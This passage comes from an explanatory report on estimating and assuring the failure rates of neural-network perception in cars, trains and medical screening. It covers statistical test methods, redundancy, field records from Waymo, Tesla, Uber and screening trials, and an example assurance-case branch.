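The same network has three times as many misses in the rainy town as in the dry one. A manufacturer that tests only in the dry town but sells the car in both would underestimate misses in the rainy town by a factor of three.

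The shares must be of encounters, because the error rates are per encounter. If it rains 10% of the time but people walk in front of cars half as often in the rain, rain accounts for about 5% of encounters, and the overall miss rate is 0.20% instead of 0.29%.

Weighting matters even if the detector never fails in the test. Suppose it passes 100,000 encounters in dry weather and 1,000 in rain without a miss. Pooling them gives a bound of 3 / 101,000, or about 0.003%. The separate bounds are 0.003% for dry weather and 0.3% for rain. If rain makes up 10% of encounters in use, the weighted bound is about 0.033%, eleven times the pooled one. Two 95% bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, so an assessor who wants 95% for the total needs a slightly higher confidence level for each. Another 1,000 encounters in rain without a miss would nearly halve the weighted bound, while another 100,000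 in dry weather would hardly lower it.

### Keeping a separate account for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this into a method for updating estimates while a system is in use. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy, night", and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. If a situation has r successes and s failures, the estimated probability of success and the remaining uncertainty are

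estimate = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

where a is the success rate the assessor assumes before seeing any data, usually 0.5. The uncertainty is 1 with no data and falls towards 0 as results come in. If the system is only 80% sure that it is raining, each result counts as 0.8 of a result for rain and 0.2 for dry weather.

They tested the method with YOLOv12, a detector that combines convolution with attention, on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images with weather labels. These are some of the results for people:

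| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled result gives no hint of the poor performance in fog. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case mainly as a shortage of data, but 22 people are enough to show a problem. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the pooled 65%. (The interval would be wider if the 22 people appeared in only a few images.)

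Weighting the recall in each situation by the situation's frequency and adding the results gives an overall recall of 65.3% again, because the frequencies came from the same test images. For a town with more fog, the assessor would have to use that town's frequencies. The method does increase the uncertainty, to 21 times that of the pooled estimate. By the formula above, a pooled estimate from about 1,150 people instead of 24,650 would be equally uncertain.

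When data are scarce, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed success rate, a. The test set contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, but the estimated recall is still 33% if a is 0.5. A cautious assessor would choose a much lower value or exclude foggy nights from the operating conditions until there are more data.

The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test set. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night, and that the total leaves out any situation nobody thought to define.

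### Starting from what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually knows something about the system before testing it. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge, expressed as a prior probability for each possible failure rate, with the test results to give the probability that the rate is below the limit. The prior is the method's weak point, because few people can defend an exact probability for every possible rate.

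In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method searches all priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the least confidence in the system. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, software in a self-driving car monitors each planned movement and decides whether to intervene. Before the test, the assessor is 90% confident that the software's failure rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. Suppose the requirement is 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸.

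The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻⁸, where the monitor breaks the requirement but is hardest to tell from a good one. After n decisions without a failure, the confidence is

0.9 × (1 − 1.09×10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 1.09×10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ]

Before the test, the odds in favour of the good rate are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. The requirement of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Each decision without a failure improves the odds slightly, and the number needed is

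n = ln(19/9) / (10⁻⁸ − 1.09×10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 75.5 million

This is a quarter of the 300 million that the 3/b rule requires. The saving comes entirely from the prior:

| Prior confidence in 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Failure-free decisions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 520 million |
| 50% | 298 million |
| 80% | 158 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor whose prior confidence is 95% already has the confidence the test was supposed to provide. The length of the test also depends on the failure rate in the prior. If the assessor were 90% confident only that the rate was no higher than 5 × 10⁻⁹, half the limit, the test would take about 149 million decisions.

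An assessor therefore has to examine the evidence for the 90%. Salako and Muhammad suggest using independent tests, experience with similar systems, and records of how carefully the team developed the software. Experts then turn this evidence into a probability through structured interviews. If a CNN misses a few percent of pedestrians in single frames, no such evidence could support a belief that its failure rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per frame. The method suits a component, such as a simple program that checks the distance to the car ahead, for which a very low failure rate is plausible for other reasons. The figures in the example are illustrative, and the paper doesn't convert failures per decision into hazards per hour.

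### What one failure does

If the monitor fails on the next decision after those 75.5 million, it has either intervened unnecessarily or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad assume that every real system makes each kind of error at a rate of at least once in 10¹⁵ decisions.

If the log records only that a failure occurred, the worst-case confidence drops from 95% to less than 0.001%. The worst prior now puts its 90% probability on a failure rate so close to zero that a failure would be nearly impossible, so the failure is strong evidence for the higher rate. By the paper's formulas, the monitor must make about 1.5 billion more decisions without a failure to bring the confidence back to 95%.

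If the log also records the kind of failure, the result depends on what the assessor can justify about each kind:

| What the log and the assessor's evidence provide | Further failure-free decisions needed |
| --- | --- |
| Kind of failure unknown | about 1.5 billion |
| Kind known, with a minimum rate for each kind of error | about 1.6 billion |
| Kind known, with a minimum only for the total rate | no number is enough |

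In the last case, the assessor's beliefs still allow for a good monitor whose only errors are false alarms. One recorded miss rules that monitor out. The worst prior gives no probability to any other good monitor, so confidence falls to zero and stays there.

The two finite figures are close in this example but diverge in longer tests. After 900 billion clean decisions, regaining confidence after a failure of known kind takes about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as when the kind is unknown. A log that omits the kind of failure therefore makes the system look easier to trust again. When the log omits it, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for each possible kind and using the lowest result.

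The method chooses these worst priors after seeing the test results, so nobody could hold them beforehand. They give a lower limit on the confidence that the stated beliefs support, which helps an assessor check whether a claim holds even under the least favorable prior those beliefs allow. They would be far too pessimistic as an estimate of the monitor's actual failure rate.

### Errors of a kind that never came up

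A random test set may contain no examples of a kind of object that the network overlooks. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for a CNN that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains.

The simple way to estimate a failure rate is to show the network randomly chosen labelled images and count the misses. If the miss rate is about 4%, estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence takes about 370,000 images. Peleska and colleagues object that it is hard to show such images are representative, because the test ignores what happens inside the network.

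Their alternative has four steps:

1. Analyse the trained network and sort images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if gradual changes can turn one into the other without altering the network's output on the way.
2. Draw random images in large batches, each big enough to include every known class at least once.
3. Calculate the miss rate in each batch, and use the variation between batches to set an upper limit.
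4. Check whether any image belongs to a class that the analysis hadn't found. If one does, enlarge the batches and continue.

The second step estimates how many images it takes to find every class. This is the coupon collector's problem, which is like buying packets of cards until you have the whole set. In the worked example, 330 of the 332 classes contain errors, and each of those 330 appears in about one image in 8,250. Finding them all takes 52,617 images on average. To be safe, Peleska and colleagues use five batches of 90,000 images, or 450,000 in total. With an average miss rate of 2%, its upper limit at 99.9% confidence is about 2.1%.

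They also estimate from simulations that a class missing from all the batches would make up at most one image in 100,000. The 3/b rule gives a similar answer. If none of 450,000 images belongs to an unknown class, we can be 95% confident that all the unknown classes together make up less than about 7 images in a million.

These numbers illustrate the calculation and don't describe a real train. Peleska and colleagues invented the number of classes and the error rates because no public collection of images of real obstacles on railway tracks existed at the time. The limit on unknown classes also applies only to the image collection. If the collection contains no fallen trees, testing the network on 450,000 images from it can't show how the network responds to one.

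### Combining hardware faults and perception errors

A car can miss a pedestrian because of a hardware fault or because of a learned error. If either is enough on its own and both are rare, the assessor can add the two rates after converting them to the same unit:

hazards per hour = (critical faults per hour × chance of an encounter while the fault lasts) + (encounters per hour × chance of a miss)

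Suppose critical faults occur at 50 FIT, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and a corrupted weight stays in memory for half an hour. If a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every ten hours, about 5% of these faults coincide with an encounter, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the network also misses one pedestrian in 10,000, those misses add 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, 4,000 times as much. Better memory protection would therefore barely reduce the total. The assessor still has to compare the 50 FIT with the limit in ISO 26262, because that limit applies only to random hardware faults and the grade used to set it already accounts for exposure.

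The share of faults that are critical can differ between conditions, since faults more easily change the network's output on images where that output is uncertain. The assessor should therefore measure the share in each condition and weight the results by the operational profile, as with the miss rate.

Adding failure rates is wrong when a hazard requires several parts to fail at once. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculate the risk for a freight train with three detection modules. Each module has two channels, one with a CNN and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so a collision requires all six channels to miss the same obstacle.

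If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. With an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day, the rates are:

- One module: 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own inputs.)
- Three modules: 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, far below the train's limit of 10⁻⁷.

The second result holds only if the six channels fail independently. Suppose one obstacle in 10,000, such as a grey object in deep shadow, defeats all six. The failure rate is then at least 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 80 times the limit. To stay within the limit, at most about one obstacle in 830,000 can defeat all six channels, and by the 3/b rule it would take a test with 2.5 million obstacles to show that. Multiplying the channels' error rates means assuming, without that test, that such obstacles are rare enough.

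Gleirscher and colleagues recognize bad weather as a common cause of failure and expect at least one channel to detect it and stop the train. To test for other links between the channels' failures, they compare which pixels each channel relied on. This is indirect evidence, because two channels can rely on different parts of a dark object and both fail to recognize it. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more convincing. Butler and Finelli had already warned against assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues also point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults.

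Adding the rates of faults and learned errors can also underestimate the risk when a fault makes learned errors more likely. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses. The crack is a hardware fault and the damp air is an environmental condition, so neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 clearly covers the combination.

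Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians when the lens is cracked but the air is dry, 0.1% when the air is damp but the lens is intact, and 30% when the lens is cracked and the air is damp. If 1% of cars have a cracked lens and the air is damp 10% of the time, both conditions hold in one encounter in 1,000. The overall miss rate is then 0.13%, nearly a third higher than the rate measured in either separate test, although the rate for a car with a cracked lens in damp air is still 30%.

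## What happened in cars and clinics

Trials, crash records and recalls can partly check a failure rate predicted from tests, but they measure the whole system, not just the network. Radiologists, radar or a remote operator may correct the network's errors or add their own, so the same CNN can have a good record in one system and a bad one in another.

### Mammography with a radiologist reading every image

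The strongest evidence for a CNN in critical use comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. All of these radiologists could use the program's findings. Transpara is based on a CNN, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

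| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The top row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after screening failed to detect it. Interval cancers are the closest available record of missed cancers, although some of these tumours may have been too small to see at screening.

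The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would miss more cancers. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set 1.20 as the highest acceptable ratio, so the result narrowly passed, with the upper end of the interval just below that limit. It doesn't show that AI-supported reading misses fewer cancers, because the difference (about 82 interval cancers against 93) could easily be due to chance.

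The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. There are signs that some would have. The European panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small but invasive, and sensitivity did not rise for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

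*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* comes closer to the CNN's own error rate than any of these figures, using data from the Norwegian screening programme. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of the interval cancers a score of 10. For the newer version 2.1, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. A clinic that installs version 2.1 is using a network that the trial didn't test, although the newer version will probably do at least as well on the cancers that radiologists can see.

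The human readers greatly reduce the harm from a low score. Suppose the network gives a 10 to 870 of 1,000 cancers, one radiologist finds 80% of the cancers in front of them, and two find 90%. The MASAI arrangement then finds 783 + 104 = 887 cancers, compared with 900 if two radiologists read everything. The network's 130 low scores cost 13 cancers, before counting any that its marks help a radiologist to notice. If nobody read the low-scoring images, all 130 would go undetected. (The calculation assumes that a low score doesn't make the single reader less attentive.)

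### Eye screening without a doctor in between

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need their retinas photographed regularly. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that, in laboratory tests, a CNN by Gulshan and colleagues detected cases that needed referral with 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity.

Google took a system that grew out of this work to 11 clinics in Thailand, and Emma Beede and colleagues described the results in 2020. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that they couldn't darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Patients with a rejected image could face a trip to a specialist even if their eyes were healthy, and slow internet connections delayed screening. A cautious monitor should reject such images rather than risk misreading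 them, but the network's laboratory accuracy had not shown how often that would happen in clinics.

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first diagnostic AI that US regulators allowed to work without a doctor checking the image. Several of its detectors for signs of disease are CNNs. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in its main trial, on 900 primary care patients, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and could grade 96.1% of cases. The manufacturer says more than 1,000 clinics now use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

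Everyday patients were harder to photograph. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, IDx-DR couldn't analyse 7.8% of patients because images were missing. It needs two photographs of each eye, which rules out anyone with only one eye. RetCAD, a competing system that accepts a single photograph, couldn't analyse 5.7% of patients.

Leaving such patients out makes a system look safer than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the program can't analyse images from 8% of the sick patients or 8% of the healthy ones. With a sensitivity of 87.2%, it finds 80 of the 92 sick patients it can analyse. If nobody follows up the eight it can't analyse, the sensitivity for the whole clinic is 80%. If the clinic refers everyone whose images fail, it finds 88 of the 100, but 72 healthy people also have to see a specialist. Many published results don't allow this calculation.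 *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 30 studies had excluded ungradable images.

A program can also reject too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a program called AI-3, used at a public health centre in Moga, India. Its type of network isn't identified in the results. Human graders found the photographs of 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable, 21 of them because of cataracts, but AI-3 rejected the photographs of only four eyes.

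AI-3 missed about 23 of the 109 eyes that human graders referred, a sensitivity of 78.9%, even though it referred a similar number in total (99). It also missed about 25 of 34 eyes with macular edema, a swelling in the centre of the retina. For retinopathy of any severity, the paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%, but the two figures are probably swapped, because AI-3 found retinopathy in only 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189.

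In autonomous screening, a specialist examines the patients whom the program refers and will notice most false alarms. Nobody examines the others, so a patient whose disease is missed goes home, and the error may not be discovered until the next screening, if then. The clinic can learn little from its records about how often this happens. To find out, an assessor would have to ask for human graders to check a random sample of the negative results.

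Some systems have performed well. EyeArt, a commercial deep-learning system whose exact architecture isn't public, detected referable disease with 95.7% sensitivity in 30,405 consecutive English screening episodes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also describes a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. That benefit comes from having the test on the spot, and even a moderately accurate network can help a patient who would otherwise have had no test.

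### How a car absorbs an error, or makes it worse

Other parts of a car's system can catch the camera network's errors, much as a radiologist can in a clinic. The tracker keeps following an object when the network misses it for a few frames. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may detect something the network missed. A separate emergency braking system can act if the main software doesn't. All of these need rules for deciding which detections to act on, and a bad rule can discard a correct one.

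On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 110 m away, travelling at about 70 km/h. By the stopping-distance formula of Feifel and colleagues, it needed about 80 m to stop even on a slippery road.

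The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path as if she had just appeared. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent false braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency brake. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

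The findings don't establish whether a CNN produced the changing labels. Unstable classification clearly contributed, but a test that counted detections would have scored this encounter as a success. A tracker that kept her positions when the label changed, or an emergency brake that was switched on, could have made the classification errors harmless or less serious.

### Recalls of a car with several sensors

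Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar and drive without anyone at the wheel. Three recent recalls show that a filing rarely gives outsiders enough information to blame the vision network. Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA don't state which kinds of network the cars use.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo traced the behaviour to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software classified the car as being in the way of the bus, so the car moved on. There were 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The car had recognised the bus, and an update to another component caused the failure.

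NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns floods. On 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty Waymo car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The perception system had again worked correctly. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which 3,791 vehicles could operate, using weather restrictions and map changes.

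NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes failures by Waymo cars in freeway construction zones, which the vision system may have partly caused. In six events in April, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added safeguards, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report attributes this to wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so it is unclear how many of the seven cases were perception errors. Waymo updated the software to improve both prioritisation and recognition.

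People who help the car can introduce errors too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an event in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the school-bus update. A Waymo car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The car correctly referred a doubtful case to a person, as selective prediction is meant to ensure, but the person's answer made the outcome worse. An assessor therefore has to measure the error rate of the people who handle such cases.

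Rech wrote in 2022 that object detection was responsible for the great majority of accidents in self-driving prototypes. The three recalls suggest that in a mature system with several sensors, prediction and planning also cause many of the failures. But three recalls are too few to estimate the share of failures due to each cause, and companies file recalls for defects, not for every near miss.

### Investigations of a car with cameras only

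Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. At a presentation that year, its engineers described a design in which a CNN processed each camera's image before a transformer combined the views. Tesla has since rewritten much of the software, and the investigators don't specify in their documents which networks the crashed cars used.

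The most informative case for an assessor concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. Tesla had added a run-time monitor, which it calls a degradation detection system, to detect such conditions and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examined nine crashes, one of them fatal. In these crashes, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

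As in the earlier fog example, the car's perception and its monitor failed in the same conditions. This is the clearest failure of perception in these official records, but the documents don't show whether the network or the camera was at fault. If glare hid the vehicle ahead from the camera, no network could have found it in the image, and the remedy would have to be another sensor or a lower speed.

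Tesla began to develop an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents (details are in NHTSA's opening document). In July NHTSA demanded an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The document may contain Tesla's own estimate of how many crashes radar would have prevented, but the title alone is not evidence of the number.

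A separate investigation covers 2.88 million Teslas and more than 50 reports of traffic violations, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks whether FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and whether it responds to them appropriately, and a car that runs a red light may have failed at either.

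The public record has even less detail on most other crashes. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance. One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deaths from heavily redacted federal filings. A filing that lists the system as engaged doesn't establish that the system caused the crash, let alone that its vision network did.

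These counts also can't show that relying on cameras alone is more dangerous than using several kinds of sensors. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million cars would require knowing how far those cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

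### Crash rates

Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless cars, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the raw counts can't be compared directly. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records from several companies to 977 separate incidents, excluded those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened under manual control, and read the remaining 736 descriptions. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police after 159 of these crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a driver.

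Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the study period, from 2021 to 2024. They had 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.1 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was very small, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Chance alone can't explain the overall difference. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 64 is about 49 to 82, which corresponds to a reduction of 60% to 76%. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but at the human rate Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. The researchers would have had to overlook about 140 crashes for Waymo's true rate to be as high as that of human drivers.

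Studies with other methods reached similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's own study found 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, a figure the company repeats in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). IIHS found 81% fewer. Injury figures somewhat overstate how safe robotaxis are, because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure.

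The crash data are also relevant to false braking, for which the ISO 21448 example used human rear-end collisions as the benchmark. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, so false braking evidently doesn't cause enough of these collisions to cancel the system's advantages. False braking could still be common, because attentive drivers behind can usually stop.

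Fatal crashes are too rare for a similar comparison. The federal data for this period include no fatal crashes, but by the 3/b rule, 50 million miles without one is only enough to conclude that the rate is below about six per 100 million miles. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, so a useful comparison is getting closer. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a system "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

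The study's cars didn't drive on freeways at the time, so the 68% figure doesn't cover freeway construction zones. It also excludes illegally passing a school bus, which doesn't count as a crash. The rate applies only to Waymo because the other companies don't publish the mileage needed for a comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all companies, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how frequent crashes are.

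### Why a good record doesn't certify the network

Suppose a car's camera network misses one pedestrian in 100, and its lidar and radar miss one in 1,000 of those. If these misses are independent, the car misses one pedestrian in 100,000. Another manufacturer's car that used the same network without lidar or radar would miss one in 100. The first car's record, though sound evidence about that car, would be almost worthless as evidence about the second.

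A network can also get worse without a visible change in the car's crash record. If an update doubled the network's misses to two in 100, the first car would miss two pedestrians in 100,000, and many of those encounters would still end without a collision. No one could detect this change from a fleet's 64 crashes over several years. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of the 64, and their categories don't separate perception errors from planning errors.

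An assessor evaluating the network needs the manufacturer's internal logs of what each sensor reported before the systems combined their results, how often the sensors disagreed, and which software version was running. Disagreements are far more common than crashes, so they can reveal a worse network long before anyone is hurt, but they don't reveal objects that every sensor missed.

### Hardware faults in working fleets

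Almost all public data on silent data corruption in deployed hardware come from data centres. Google engineers reported in 2021 that a few processor cores per several thousand machines computed wrongly without any warning. Most of these errors came from lasting defects in the cores rather than from particle strikes. Meta reported in 2024 that a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 language model. It attributed six of them to silent data corruption.

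Six events in about 21 million GPU-hours come to roughly 280 FIT. That is 28 times the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT, but the two figures measure different things. Meta counted corruptions that somebody noticed, whether or not they would have changed a decision, and any that nobody noticed are missing. The chips were also data-centre models, running a training program instead of a CNN in a car. The figure is mainly a reason to ask a supplier of automotive chips for field data of its own. (Rech credits chip designers with reducing the error rates of processors and GPUs that run CNNs by orders of magnitude over a decade.)

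No comparable public count exists for cars, and crash statistics can't replace one. At the 50 FIT of critical faults from the earlier example, a fleet of 3,871 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 0.7 such faults a year. If 3.2 million private cars each drove one hour a day, they would have about 58. If 5% of those coincided with a pedestrian in the car's path, about three a year could hurt someone. Nobody could identify those three crashes by looking for patterns among the millions on US roads.

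An investigator who suspects that a soft error caused a particular crash has little evidence to examine. The chip is undamaged and passes every test afterwards. Restarting the computer reloads the weights and erases the flipped bit, and silent corruption leaves no entry in the error log. In 2008, an Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice off Western Australia after one of its data units sent wrong values to the flight computers, and more than 100 people were injured. The aircraft had no neural network, and its units recorded far more than most cars do. Even so, Australian investigators spent three years on the case and could neither confirm nor rule out a particle strike as the trigger.

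The best available check is to replay the recorded sensor data through the same software on a computer known to work properly. If the network misses the pedestrian again, the error is almost certainly learned. If it now detects the pedestrian, a hardware fault becomes more plausible, although small timing differences between the two runs can also change a tracker's output. The check works only if the manufacturer kept the exact weights and the car stored the raw images, since a log of final detections would omit the pedestrian in either case.

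## Writing the assessment and deciding on deployment

After testing, someone has to decide whether the car may use its pedestrian detector. An assurance case justifies that decision with a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Critics can then challenge a particular step instead of the general conclusion. The National Academies cite as an example UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

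### One branch of an assurance case

A full case for the example car would have separate branches for hardware faults, false braking and missed pedestrians. This is the branch for missed pedestrians, with invented figures:

The claim is that in daylight, on town streets, at up to 50 km/h, the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in the car's path.

ARGUMENT   90% of encounters happen in dry weather and 10% in rain.
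           Weight the upper limit for each by its share and add them.

EVIDENCE   Dry:   2 misses in 12,000 encounters, so at most 0.060%
           Rain:  1 miss in 2,000 encounters, so at most 0.279%
           Shares: traffic survey in six towns

RESULT     0.9 × 0.060% + 0.1 × 0.279% = 0.082%, below 0.1%
```

A miss again means failing for at least half a second to detect a pedestrian less than 55 m away. Each upper limit has 97.5% confidence, so both hold with at least 95% confidence.

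Safety engineers call a doubt that could overturn the argument a defeater. This branch has at least four:

- The test cars may have met few pedestrians in low sun. If 5% of encounters happen in low sun and the detector misses 2% of those pedestrians, these misses alone use up the whole limit.
- The people who labelled the video may have overlooked the same dark figures as the network, which would make the count of misses too low. A lidar on the test cars would provide a separate count.
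- The team may have run the recordings through the FP32 network on a server, while the car runs an INT8 version.
- Most of the rain may have fallen in two wet weeks in one town. The 2,000 encounters would then be worth fewer than 2,000 independent ones.

The team has to answer each doubt with evidence or narrow the claim. Suppose it finds only 40 encounters in low sun, records 300 more, and the detector misses six of the new ones. The claim no longer holds for all daylight, so the team excludes low sun from the operating conditions and adds a program that recognizes glare, switches automatic braking off and warns the driver.

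That program makes errors too. The National Academies warn that a system for recognizing its own operating conditions can threaten safety if it relies on machine learning. If the program fails to recognize one low-sun scene in ten, braking stays on in those scenes and the detector misses 2% of the pedestrians. These misses add 0.01% of all encounters, bringing the total to about 0.09%. The claim still holds, but with little room for error in either the 2% or the one-in-ten estimate.

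### Where a published example is weak

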